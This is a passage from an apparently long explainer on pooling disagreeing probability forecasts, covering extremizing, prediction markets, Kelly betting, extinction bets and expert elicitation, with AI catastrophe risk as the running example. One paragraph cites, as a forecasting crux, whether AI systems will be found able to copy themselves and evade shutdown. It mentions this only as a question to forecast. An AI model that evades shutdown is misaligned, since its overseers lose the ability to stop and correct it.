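The best-known evidence comes from the study of geopolitical forecasts that also favored the geometric pool. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) multiplied the pooled log-odds by a fitted factor and beat several widely used rules. The best factor under the Brier score lay between 1.16 and 3.92, according to *Aggregating forecasts*. Factors in that range would turn a pooled forecast of 30% into anything from 27% to 3.5%. The study had only 69 outcomes from which to estimate the factor, and its large number of forecasters can't make up for that.

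A forecaster later tried several factors on 899 resolved questions from Metaculus, giving recent forecasts more weight:

| Rule | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.122 |
| Geometric pool | 0.116 |
| Geometric pool, d = 1.55 | 0.111 |
| Geometric pool, d set by the number of forecasters | 0.111 |
| The same, moving away from 36% and not from 50% | 0.106 |

Two of the improvements rely on hindsight. The forecaster chose 1.55 because it did well on these questions, and 36% is the share of them that resolved "yes". The fourth row is a fairer test, because its factor comes from a formula by Neyman and Roughgarden that uses only the number of forecasters.

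Another analyst of Metaculus forecasts was less impressed by extremizing. By the site's own measure, its users were underconfident by about 22% before 2020 and by only 4% afterwards, so a factor that suited the early years would have been too large later. When the two analysts tuned d on the latest 100 resolved questions and applied it to the next ones, the results over the most recent 200 or so questions were hard to distinguish from those of the plain geometric pool. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) separate three ways in which combining forecasts can help: reducing bias, reducing noise and bringing together information. We can't tell from a fitted d which of these it achieves. On Metaculus it may mostly have corrected underconfidence, which later shrank.

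### What it does to 20% and 0.12%

The factors that worked on ordinary questions have drastic effects on the running example:

| Factor d | Geometric pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extremizing) | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| 1.16 | 0.9% | 7.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.23% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| 3.92 | about 1 in 8 million | 0.02% |

Extremizing the geometric pool with the geopolitical study's range of factors gives results that span five orders of magnitude. Any factor above about 1.66 puts the result below the skeptics' 0.12%, so a policymaker who consulted only skeptics would be more worried than one who also consulted people who put the risk at 20%.

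Extremizing lowers the pooled forecast here because the reference point is 50%. The concerned camp's 20% therefore counts as evidence against catastrophe, and extremizing adds it to the skeptics' evidence. Almost nobody in the concerned camp would accept that reading of their forecast, because most of them think they have found reasons to worry more than an uninformed person would.

The choice of d can also change a policymaker's decision. If she acts on any risk above 3%, she would act on the extremized linear pool only while d is below about 1.6.

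### Moving away from a prior

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) uses rain in Phoenix, Arizona, to explain why 50% is often the wrong reference point. It rains there on about 10% of days, so a forecast of 40% is bolder than one of 30%, although it is closer to 50%. The paper defines extremizing as moving the pooled forecast further from the base rate, the probability that everyone would give before seeing any specific evidence.

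The formula follows from counting that starting point once. Suppose n forecasters have the same prior and entirely separate evidence. Each one's log-odds are the prior's log-odds plus whatever her own evidence adds. Adding up the forecasts includes the prior n times, so the analyst has to subtract it n − 1 times, which gives n × mean − (n − 1) × prior. Replacing n with a factor d allows for evidence that partly overlaps:

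log-odds = d × mean log-odds − (d − 1) × prior log-odds

With a prior of 50%, whose log-odds are zero, this is the common version again.

Neyman and Roughgarden studied the same adjustment for numerical estimates, such as next year's economic growth, and other people carried it over to log-odds. They asked which extremizing factor d does best in the worst case, where an adversary decides what each expert knows. They assumed only that experts' information has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra expert adds less when the others' information is already known. They scored each method by how much it guarantees of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the experts' information would achieve. With two experts, picking one at random guarantees half of that improvement, averaging them guarantees 71%, and averaging and then extremizing by 1.29 guarantees 76%. As the number of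 experts grows, the best factor rises toward 1.73.

These factors are compromises between 1, which d should be when the experts all know the same things, and n, which it should be when they know entirely different things. Because the factors depend on n, they also bring back the problem of counting heads. If the analyst treats the two camps as two experts, extremizing turns 1.7% into 0.53%. If she counts all 22 participants, the factor is 1.68 and the result is 0.11%, though the panel still contains the same two worldviews.

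The choice of prior matters even more than the choice of d. These are the results for the camps' geometric pool with d = 1.5:

| Prior | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23% |
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 6.7% |
| 1 in a million | 70% |

Extremizing lowers the pooled forecast if the prior is above 1.7% and raises it if the prior is below. The camps would choose very different priors, and each camp's choice would move the result toward the other camp's view. A skeptic who considers the end of civilization an extraordinary claim might start at 0.1%, which raises the pooled forecast to 6.7%. A concerned participant who expects failure by default might start at 50%, which lowers it to 0.23%.

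The 70% in the last row comes from starting at one in a million. From that starting point, even the skeptics' 0.12% implies that they have found evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1,200, though no skeptic arrived at 0.12% that way. The formula then adds part of the concerned camp's evidence.

Weather records establish the base rate in Phoenix, but there are no records of civilizations that built advanced AI. The camps therefore disagree partly about which prior to use.

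### When to extremize less, or in reverse

How far to extremize depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which may not be clear from the forecasts alone. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example in which someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin, tosses it and gets heads. Anyone who sees the toss should put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If two forecasters both say 2/3 because they saw the same toss, the best combined forecast is still 2/3. If they saw different tosses of the coin, it is 4/5.

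When forecasters' information overlaps, the best combined forecast can be closer to the prior than their average is, which Lichtendahl and colleagues call anti-extremizing. In a version of their example, two analysts forecast whether the next borrower will default on a loan. They know nothing about the default rate, so both start at 50%, and each looks at two past loans. One finds two defaults and forecasts 75%, and the other finds one default and forecasts 50%, so their average is 62.5%. If they have one loan in common, together they have seen two defaults in three loans, and the best combined forecast is 60%.

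If the two analysts looked at four different loans, three borrowers defaulted and the correct forecast is 67%, so whoever combines their forecasts should extremize the average. If one loan was in both files, it must have been a default, because the first analyst saw only defaults. The analysts then saw three loans in total, two of which ended in default, and the correct forecast is 60%. The average is too high because it counts the shared default twice.

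Overlap is the main condition for anti-extremizing, but forecasts that fall on both sides of the base rate are another sign that it may be needed. In *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, the published version of the work, the best combination was less extreme than the average in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set, and much more often when the forecasts straddled the base rate. The forecasts came from statistical models predicting events such as loan defaults and defective used cars, where the base rate is known from thousands of cases. In the 2017 paper's two tests, the full method improved the average log score by only about 1% over a simple average.

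The factor should also be lower when forecasters are overconfident. If two forecasters start from even odds and have separate evidence, their pooled forecast needs no extremizing when both treat their evidence as twice as strong as it is. If they overstate it more than that, the pooled forecast needs anti-extremizing, or moving toward even odds.

Both warning signs apply to the camps. They have much the same information, and their forecasts fall on opposite sides of any prior between 0.12% and 20%. But anti-extremizing still requires a prior. With d = 0.75, the pooled forecast of 1.7% rises to 2.7% if the prior is 10% and falls to 0.8% if it is 0.1%.

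### Whether the camps hold separate information

The two groups in the 2023 project had already heard each other's main arguments. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar expect the right amount of extremizing to fall as forecasters collaborate and share resources. They report that teams of superforecasters, who share what they know, often need little or no extremizing.

A defender of extremizing could answer that people who have read the same arguments may still base their forecasts on different ones. In the same paper, a forecaster's information is whatever she bases her estimate on. Two people can watch the same campaign speech and make different forecasts because one attended to the words and the other to the audience. Perhaps concerned participants rely on the large mammals that humans drove to extinction, while skeptics rely on the long record of failed predictions of doom. If so, a good combined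 forecast should use both.

The reply has some force for forecasters who haven't shared their evidence. It is weaker here, because each camp knew the other's evidence and had weighed it. The skeptics' 0.12% already reflects their judgment of the mammal argument, and extremizing would count that argument again at the weight the concerned camp gives it.

Estimating the overlap from the forecasts would make matters worse. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar do this for ordinary questions, on the principle that people with the same information tend to give similar forecasts. It worked reasonably well on 123 events forecast by 44 superforecasters, improving the Brier score from 0.128 for the geometric pool to 0.123. But the principle holds only if everyone reasons from the same starting point and disagrees only because they have different information. An analyst who applied it to 20% and 0.12% would take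 the huge gap as a sign that the camps know very different things, and would extremize heavily. An extremizing factor of about 1 between the camps is safer.

### Extremizing inside one camp

The case for extremizing is stronger within a camp, whose members share a worldview and may therefore have similar priors. Suppose a concerned camp includes a specialist in hacking, a researcher who tests models for deception and a historian of arms control. Each knows things the others don't. If they forecast before talking to one another and all end up above their starting estimates, their combined evidence probably justifies a higher figure than the average of their forecasts.

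The reference point should then be the camp's own prior, which the analyst has to ask for separately, before the members study the specific evidence. The following example uses d = 1.5 and invented priors of 5% for the concerned camp and 0.05% for the skeptics:

| | Camp's forecast | Moved away from 50% | Moved away from the camp's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned camp | 20% | 11% | 35% |
| Skeptical camp | 0.12% | 0.004% | 0.19% |
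| Linear pool of the two | 10.1% | 5.6% | 17.7% |

The wrong reference point would cut the combined estimate almost in half, while the right one would raise it by three-quarters.

Real camps meet these conditions only partly. The estimates of the most and least worried skeptics in the 2023 project differed by a factor of 20,000, which suggests that their priors differed too. If the camp has been through Delphi rounds, the analyst should extremize only the first-round answers, because later answers already include what members learned from each other.

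To fit d, she also needs resolved questions that the same kind of people answered under the same conditions, since a factor that suits strangers working alone will be too large for a team. She should choose the d that gives the best average log score on the older questions and then check it on newer ones. If it does no better there than d = 1, she should leave the pooled forecast unchanged.

The questions must also include events as unlikely as the one at issue, which is much harder to arrange. To tell a pool of 1.7% from its extremized version of 0.23%, she would want many unrelated questions on which the geometric pool is about 1.7%. Even if 1.7% is right, there is a 5% chance that none of the events in 175 such questions happens. The 2022 tournament's 38 resolved questions are far too few.

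### Signs of misuse

The clearest sign of unjustified extremizing is a final figure more extreme than every forecast on the panel, with no explanation of the separate evidence that supports it. In the opening example, an analyst could name three pieces of evidence, one for each person. If she listed the evidence behind each camp's forecast, she would find the same arguments on both lists.

Taking the extremizing factor from geopolitical questions is also a bad sign, as is fitting it to a linear pool and then using it on a geometric one. Geometric pooling already gives more extreme results than linear pooling. For the two camps, switching from the linear to the geometric pool has the same effect as extremizing the linear pool by a factor of 1.85, so extremizing the geometric pool by a further 1.5 amounts to a factor of about 2.8 in all.

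Choosing the factor d after seeing the pooled figure is harder to detect, because with 50% as the reference point, a d between 1 and 2 can put the geometric pool anywhere from 1.7% to 0.03%. An analyst can guard against suspicion of this by recording d and the reference point before collecting any forecasts, and by publishing the unextremized pool beside the extremized one.

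## Using prediction markets and bets

Prediction markets combine judgments through trading, whereas in every method so far an analyst chooses the formula or the weights. People buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and observers read the price as a probability, so a price of 30 cents implies a forecast of about 30%. A trader who disagrees with the price can profit by correcting it, which gives her a reason to act on what she knows. Her influence on the price depends on how much money she has and how much of it she is willing to bet.

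### How bets combine into a price

Someone who thinks a contract is too cheap has to decide how much to stake. Staking everything maximizes her expected profit, but she goes broke the first time she loses. The Kelly rule, popular with serious gamblers, has her stake the fraction of her money that makes it grow fastest over a long run of bets. This is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of her wealth. If she believes the probability is p and the price is m:

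- when p is above m, she stakes (p − m)/(1 − m) of her money on Yes;
- when p is below m, she stakes (m − p)/m of it on No.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out the price when everyone bets this way. A Yes contract costs m and a No contract costs 1 − m. Dividing the stake by the cost gives the number of contracts, which has the same form on both sides: a trader with money w wants w × (p − m)/(m(1 − m)) contracts, and a negative number means that she buys No. Every Yes needs a matching No, so the price settles where these numbers add up to zero. The m(1 − m) cancels out, and if each w is a share of all the money in the market, what remains is

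m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

This is linear pooling, with each trader's share of the money as her weight. If each camp brings $100, the price is 10.06 cents, and the bets look like this:

| | Concerned camp | Skeptical camp |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 20% | 0.12% |
| Stake | $11.05 on Yes | $98.81 on No |
| Contracts | 109.9 | 109.9 |
| Money if the catastrophe happens | $198.81 | $1.19 |
| Money if it does not | $88.95 | $111.05 |

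With the same beliefs, the price falls to 2.1% if skeptics hold 90% of the money and rises to 18.0% if the concerned camp does.

The skeptics stake 99% of their money in the table because they see a nearly certain gain of $11. Few people would bet that much on anything. Cautious bettors often stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount instead, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that each trader's weight is then their wealth times that fraction. If the two camps had equal money, and the skeptics staked a quarter of the Kelly amount while the concerned camp staked all of it, the price would be 16.0%.

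Traders who follow other rules produce other averages. Kets, Pennock and colleagues, in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, note that when traders don't mind risk, the price is a quantile of their beliefs, which can be far from the average. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, prove that the price converges to the geometric mean of beliefs if traders have exponential utility, meaning that the dollars they are willing to risk don't depend on how rich they are. For the two camps, the price would be:

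| How traders bet | Equal money | Skeptics hold 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly rule | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Indifferent to risk, staking everything | 20% | 10% |
| Exponential utility, both camps equally cautious | 1.7% | 1.7% |

An observer who sees only a price of 10% therefore cannot tell whether it came from two equally rich camps of Kelly bettors or from gamblers among whom the skeptics hold nine-tenths of the money. *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (2024), which analyzes a market with just two investors, also concludes that prices and beliefs can differ markedly.

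### How repeated bets move money to the accurate

When a Kelly bettor gives an event probability p and the market probability is m, her money is multiplied by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it does not. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on evidence, with each trader's share of the money treated as the probability that she is right.

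Suppose the camps bet on a series of unrelated events, each of which the concerned camp puts at 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%. After one event fails to happen, the concerned camp's share of the money falls from 50% to 44.5%. After ten, its share is about 10%, and the market price has dropped from 10.1% to 2.1%. One event that happens would undo the effect of 23 that didn't.

The same calculation gave the 2022 tournament's experts odds of 65 to 1 over its superforecasters on four AI results. Like that calculation, a market would overcount results with a common cause, although money would move between the camps more slowly if bettors staked only part of the Kelly amount.

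Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the market can fall behind its best trader. Let L be the market's total log loss, which is its log score with the sign reversed, added up over all the events. Let Lᵢ be the same total for trader i, who starts with a share wᵢ of the money. Multiplying the ratios from every round shows that her final share is wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ). Nobody can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1, and therefore

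L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

The bound holds for every trader and every sequence of outcomes, even one picked by an adversary. If the best trader started with half the money, the market's total loss exceeds hers by at most 0.69, and if she started with a tenth, by at most 2.30. Averaged over a hundred events, either gap is small, but for a single event the bound is weak. If the catastrophe happened, a market at 10.06% would lose 2.30 and the concerned camp 1.61, a difference of almost the full 0.69.

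### Why prices need not reach the truth

A market can do almost as well as its best trader and still be wrong, since every trader may be wrong. Kets and colleagues studied a market in which the same kind of event recurs with a fixed probability and traders never change their beliefs. If everyone bets the full Kelly amount, the trader with the best expected log score ends up with all the money, and the price settles at that trader's belief.

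Which camp eventually wins depends on whether the true frequency of catastrophe is above or below about 4.2%. If catastrophes happened in 5% of comparable worlds, the concerned camp would eventually hold all the money and the price would settle at 20%. If they happened in 4%, the skeptics would win and the price would settle at 0.12%.

Smaller bets can make a market's long-run forecast more accurate. Kets and colleagues simulated a market with two traders who believed 30% and 80% when the true probability was 60%. When both staked a hundredth of the Kelly amount, both survived, and the average price was close to 60% because the less accurate trader kept pulling it down from 80%.

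Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, dispute how general this is. They reran the experiment a million times and found that, for many values of the true probability, the average price differed from it by more than chance could explain. They also proved that the error vanishes only as the bets shrink to zero. Staking a hundredth of the Kelly amount implies far more risk aversion than experiments find in people. The errors were much larger at a quarter or a half of the Kelly amount, which they consider realistic.

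In one of Bottazzi and Giachini's examples, the true probability is 20% and the two traders believe 10% and 32%. The average price is 31.9%, further from the truth than the first trader's belief. The trader at 32% gets nearly all the money because, when the truth is 20%, the log score gives 10% a slightly worse score than 32%. But they also find that when more than one trader survives, the average price loses less information about the true probability than any single trader's belief, as measured by the log score.

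They also tested a case in which one of the two traders adopts the last price as her belief in every round. The price drifts to the second trader's belief, even if the first trader started out knowing the truth. Delphi panelists who follow the group's estimates risk giving up a correct belief in the same way.

Traders can still disagree after a market's price settles. *The Informational Content of the Limit Order Book* (2016) examines the offers to buy and sell in prediction markets and reports little evidence that traders' beliefs came together in the way Aumann's theorem would suggest.

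### A catastrophe that happens at most once

These results all concern long series of bets, in which accuracy determines who ends up with the money. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, and nobody would be trading afterwards. A market on it would therefore weight people's judgments by money they had earned in property, software or cryptocurrency, or had inherited, and having that money doesn't show that someone can judge the risk from AI.

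Splitting the question into yearly markets barely helps. If each camp spreads its probability evenly over the 74 years to 2100, the concerned camp expects a risk of about 0.3% a year, so it thinks a quiet year is only slightly less likely than the skeptics do. After ten quiet years, the concerned camp's share of the money would fall from 50% to about 49%.

An organizer could instead give traders play money to bet on AI questions that resolve within a year or two. Traders would then at least earn their winnings by forecasting AI. But giving each person the same amount would again favor the larger camp, so it would be better to give each camp the same total. The choice of questions would then determine the weights, as it does with seed questions.

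### Markets compared with polls

Markets have a good record on ordinary questions, but much of their advantage seems to come from features that a poll can copy. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports the largest early experiment, which randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls on 261 geopolitical events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams beat the market when the analysts gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters, then moved the combined probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. The team polls' lead was largest in the early stages of long questions.

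A later experiment compared the two methods with the same people. In the Good Judgment Project's market, 535 traders had to state their probability each time they placed an order, so researchers could set the price against the stated beliefs on 113 questions. These are the average Brier scores, on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
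| Market price | 0.227 |
| Recent beliefs only, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized | 0.210 |

The gap between the last figure and the market price could be due to chance. But averaging the extremized beliefs with the price was significantly more accurate than the price alone, so the traders' stated beliefs contained information missing from the price. Prices did best just before a question closed, and stated beliefs did better when the outcome was months away, so prices may be a poor guide to a question about 2100.

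Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared markets and team polls on 136 questions, using both a large ordinary crowd and a small crowd of proven forecasters:

| | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team polls | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The elite crowds were less than a third the size of the ordinary ones and still did about 21% better. The difference between markets and polls was a third as large, and chance could explain it. Elite forecasters partly chose which system to join, so the comparison of markets and polls is less reliable for them. Organizers of AI risk forecasts should therefore worry more about whom to include than about whether to use a market or a poll. The tournament evidence doesn't show which camp of AI experts has the better forecasters.

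The newest comparisons mostly concern interest rates. A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, described in Fortune (2026), found that forecasts from Kalshi, a US prediction market, were as accurate as Wall Street's. The outcome that Kalshi traders thought most likely was correct for every Federal Reserve decision from 2022 through June 2025. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, with professional superforecasters on 25 central-bank meetings. The superforecasters had the better average Brier score, 0.102 against Polymarket's 0.126.

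Karvetski works for Good Judgment, the company that sells those forecasts. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reworked the comparison as a betting strategy. Someone who bet against Polymarket whenever the superforecasters disagreed with it would have made $477 on 6,393 one-dollar bets, a return of 7.5%. The column also found that the contest was less one-sided than this suggests. Central bank decisions are some of the easiest events to bet on because the banks announce them on fixed dates and in plain terms, whereas AI catastrophe is close to the opposite.

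### A winning bet on extinction pays nobody

A Yes contract on human extinction pays out only if everyone is dead, so its holder can never collect. A trader who puts the risk at 20% therefore has no more reason to buy it than one who puts it at 0.12%. Both would rather hold No contracts, so the Yes price should fall toward zero whatever they believe.

On Manifold, where people trade with play money, prices in markets on AI wiping out humanity are well above zero, but they are more like the results of an opinion poll. At one point, the markets on this happening by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood between 12% and 13%. Taken literally, those prices imply almost no risk between 2060 and 2150. Traders who found this absurd had little to gain from correcting it.

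Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, set up a Manifold market on human extinction by 2030, designed to avoid the problem that nobody could collect winnings after extinction. The site cancels the market before the deadline and refunds the stakes, but until then traders can buy, wait for the price to rise and sell at a profit, so they are betting on what other traders will think. The market gave a 13% chance of extinction, while another user's similar market gave 5%. Yudkowsky's readers may be more worried than most, and nothing in the design makes the two prices converge.

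### Money locked up until 2100

At 4% interest, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents today. Even if a winning bet on catastrophe could pay out, an exchange that paid no interest on traders' stakes would not attract bets from either camp. The concerned camp, which puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, would pay at most 1.1 cents for a Yes contract, and the skeptics would pay at most 5.5 cents for a No contract. The two contracts together have to cost a dollar, so the camps would never trade, although one gives catastrophe 167 times the probability that the other does.

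This problem is milder in shorter markets, but it still matters for tiny probabilities. If a one-year market prices a disaster at 3%, a skeptic who thinks it practically impossible can buy No for 97 cents and collect $1 after a year. Her return is 3.1%, less than she would earn in a bank account paying 4%. Prices below about 4% may therefore reflect interest rates as much as risk, and the skeptical camp's 0.12% is far below that. Exchanges can reduce the distortion by paying interest on deposits.

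### Thin markets

Few people trade on AI disasters. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) examines Kalshi and Polymarket, where traders now exchange billions of dollars a month. About 90% of Kalshi's volume is on sports. Its analysis, by a former technology chief of the forecasting site Metaculus, counts 2,821 markets on risks, mostly geopolitical ones, with $3.8 billion in volume. The markets on AI number in the dozens and total about $25 million. Traders in these markets bet on which laboratory will have the best model on a certain date, so the prices don't measure the risk of harm.

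Manifold, which uses play money, hosts markets on AI harm. One user created a series on how many people an AI disaster would kill before 2029. At one point, traders gave a 55% chance to at least 1,000 deaths and 56% to at least 10,000. These probabilities are inconsistent, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Most markets in the series had fewer than 15 traders, and the busiest had 28.

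In a busy market, someone would quickly remove the contradiction. Buying Yes on 1,000 deaths for 55 cents and No on 10,000 for 44 cents costs 99 cents and pays at least a dollar. But the guaranteed profit is one cent, and the trader might wait years for it.

Software can keep a prediction market open when few people are trading, but it can't supply informed traders. In a traditional market, traders need to find someone willing to take the other side. Atanasov and colleagues tested an alternative in which a program always offers to trade and adjusts the price by formula. With their settings, buying 100 contracts moved a price from 50% to about 60%. In a randomized comparison with about 1,300 people and 147 questions, the automated markets were more accurate than the traditional ones, especially on questions that attracted few traders.

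More money doesn't reliably help either. Asterisk found that Kalshi and Polymarket markets with higher volume were more accurate only if they ran for 90 days or more. Markets on technical risks that few people enjoy betting on will probably resemble Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets, which averaged $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, which they did.

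### Disputed rules

Someone has to decide whether an event meets a market's terms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model in early 2025, technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value. A reader of the Manifold markets asked whether that would count as a disaster causing $1 trillion in damage. The creators probably meant direct damage, but not all of them had said so. A trader also asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus, and the market's creator had not decided.

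The rules can also differ between markets that look alike. The series on deaths before 2029 counted only disasters in which an AI acted maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgment. Another market, which also covered deliberate misuse by people and economic damage, gave a 32% chance of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses before 2030. A trader who disagrees with these prices may only be reading the rules differently. Traders also have a reason to argue for the reading that pays them.

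### Betting by loan

The payout problem disappears if the skeptic pays first and the worried person repays more later if the world survives. The economist Bryan Caplan once made such a bet with Yudkowsky. In spring 2024 a donor who thinks the risk of extinction is tiny made a larger one with Greg Colbourn, who put the chance of extinction by the end of 2027 at close to 50%. The donor sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign Colbourn supports that aims to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he owes the donor, or an organization of the donor's choice, €20,000 plus inflation.

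At a 50% chance of extinction, Colbourn's expected repayment equals the sum he received, so the terms seem to match his belief. As a loan, however, the bet costs him about 21% a year above inflation. Commenters objected that he could have borrowed more cheaply, since other lenders wouldn't be repaid after extinction either. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because his income was irregular, and that his main purpose was to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. He also thought money for PauseAI would do much more good in 2024 than later. The interest rate he accepted therefore reflects several things besides his probability of doom.

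The donor's terms are even weaker evidence of how likely he thought extinction was. He put the risk at about one in ten million a year, but allowed about 10% for the chance of not getting the full benefit of the repayment, which is some 270,000 times the extinction risk he saw over the period of the bet. His willingness to bet therefore doesn't show whether he believed the risk was 0.12% or one in a million.

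Collateral would reduce the risk of default, but the worried person gains only if she can spend the money before the catastrophe, and pledging the same amount as security largely cancels that gain. Colbourn considered pledging his house as collateral, but was told that a court would probably not enforce the contract. Relying on the borrower's reputation avoids the need for collateral, but limits such bets to people with reputations worth protecting.

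Loans also work poorly when the risk is spread over decades, as in the running example. A 20% chance that no one repays in 2100 justifies paying about 0.3 percentage points a year more in interest than on a loan certain to be repaid. Ordinary doubts about whether a borrower's heirs will honor a debt in 74 years would affect the rate far more. Loans suit people who expect catastrophe within a few years, but most of the risk in the concerned camp's median estimate comes later.

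### Betting on smaller harms and on cruxes

Markets can pay out on disasters that most people survive, and these disasters can recur, so money can move to the traders who judge them well. The Manifold series on deaths was an attempt to use this. Wars and epidemics tend to follow a regular curve, with large ones much rarer than small ones, and prices for AI disasters of several sizes would trace the same kind of curve.

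Dividing the price for a larger disaster by the price for a smaller one gives the chance that the smaller disaster grows into the larger. The camps disagree more about this chance than about the chance of a first accident. The 55% and 56% above are inconsistent, since they imply a chance of 102%. Someone who expects AI to go from killing a few people to killing everyone in one step has no reason to accept an extinction estimate extrapolated from the prices for smaller disasters.

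Cruxes are easier to bet on. The best shared crux from the 2023 project was whether evaluators would find that AI systems can copy themselves and evade shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%. Both sides would therefore expect to profit from a bet at 13%, the price that Kelly bettors with equal money would reach. The outcome should be known by 2030, and the winners could spend their money.

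An analyst could combine such a price with each camp's conditional forecasts. At a price of 50%, the skeptics' median answers would imply a 0.55% risk of existential catastrophe, about five times what their own 1% forecast for the event the market covers implies. The concerned camp's answers would imply 23.9%. The gap between the camps would shrink from a factor of 167 to about 43. The market would supply only the part of the forecast that can be scored, and the skeptics would have to trust its price over their own 1%.

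Traders can also bet directly on a conditional question, with refunds if the condition isn't met. For example, they might bet on whether an AI disaster will kill a million people, given that one has already killed a thousand. These markets tend to attract little trading because traders must tie up money in bets that the exchange will probably cancel. According to Asterisk, Metaculus has tried conditional questions without betting, but potential users of the answers have not adopted them.

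### Reading the risk from interest rates

The bond market is large enough that thin trading isn't a problem. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher interest if many investors expected a catastrophe. In the standard textbook model, the interest rate after inflation is the sum of people's impatience, their yearly chance of dying, and a term that rises with expected income growth.

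The concerned camp's 20% risk, spread evenly to 2100, would add about 0.3 percentage points to long-term interest rates, and the skeptics' 0.12% would add practically nothing. These rates often move by more than 0.3 points within a year for unrelated reasons. If the whole 20% fell within the next ten years, it would add about 2.2 points and be much easier to see.

The third part makes a high interest rate ambiguous. Investors who expect AI to make everyone rich have less reason to save, as do those who expect a catastrophe, so either belief would raise rates. Low rates would be more informative because they would be evidence against both a boom and a catastrophe in the near future. They would still reflect the views of wealthier investors more heavily, and the largest holders of government bonds include central banks and pension funds, which buy them mostly for reasons unrelated to AI forecasts.

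## Keeping the camps apart in the answer

A single figure of 10%, whether from a market or a formula, hides how far apart the camps are. An analyst can avoid this by reporting each camp's figure without combining them. Climate researchers have argued for this approach since the 1990s.

### Why some analysts refuse to combine

In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), David Keith concluded that combining them is rarely appropriate. He worked on climate change, where experts often disagree because they trust different models of how the climate responds. He recommended analyzing several scenarios separately, or looking for adaptable strategies that do reasonably well whichever expert is right.

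His collaborator Granger Morgan, of Carnegie Mellon University, gives a similar reason in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a set of lecture slides. He warns that when experts use very different models, the combined forecast may not represent anyone's judgment. He prefers to show the whole range.

*Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft guide from the US Climate Change Science Program, gives another argument for keeping expert views separate. A pollster wants the average answer because she is trying to learn what a population thinks. Someone who interviews climate experts is trying to learn about the climate, and one expert may be right when all the others are wrong. The guide therefore recommends working out what follows from each expert's view, so that decision-makers can see whether the differences matter to them.

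Morgan led the work on the guide, so these are the views of one small circle. Their arguments against linear pooling are also weaker than they look. If one camp is right and the analyst has sound weights, the linear pool is the correct figure to bet on, even if nobody believes it. But nobody has sound weights for the two AI camps, and readers can't see that from a single pooled figure.

Morgan also says that analysts should never feed a combined distribution into a nonlinear model, one in which doubling the input does not double the output. This rule is right about averaged estimates but too strict for linear pools of whole distributions. Suppose damage grows with the square of warming, and one expert is sure of 2 °C of warming while another is sure of 4 °C. The damages are 4 and 16 units, which average 10, but the average warming of 3 °C gives only 9. A linear pool that keeps both values,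 at 50% each, gives the correct average of 10.

### Interviewing experts one at a time

Climate sensitivity is how much the world's average temperature would eventually rise if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1995 Morgan and Keith published interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists, who each gave a probability distribution for it.

According to the slides, Morgan chooses experts for such interviews to cover every major view in the field, since a representative sample could miss a minority school. To limit anchoring, he asks for the highest and lowest plausible values first and the best estimate last. He also asks the experts how the true value could fall outside the limits they gave. In his example, a colleague says the drive to the airport takes at most 45 minutes, then remembers a 60-minute trip that made him miss a flight, and raises his upper limit to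 65.

Morgan usually brings a younger researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with published work. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the work and changes the answer. More often the expert knows it and distrusts it, for example because of how the other group calibrated its instruments. The reason for that distrust is useful to a decision-maker, and averaging the answers would lose it.

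The table shows three of the 16 answers and the average of all 16. The figures come from data reprinted in Ha-Duong (2008), *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinions in the Transferable Belief Model*.

| | Below 1.5 °C | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | Above 4.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 2 | 30% | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Expert 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
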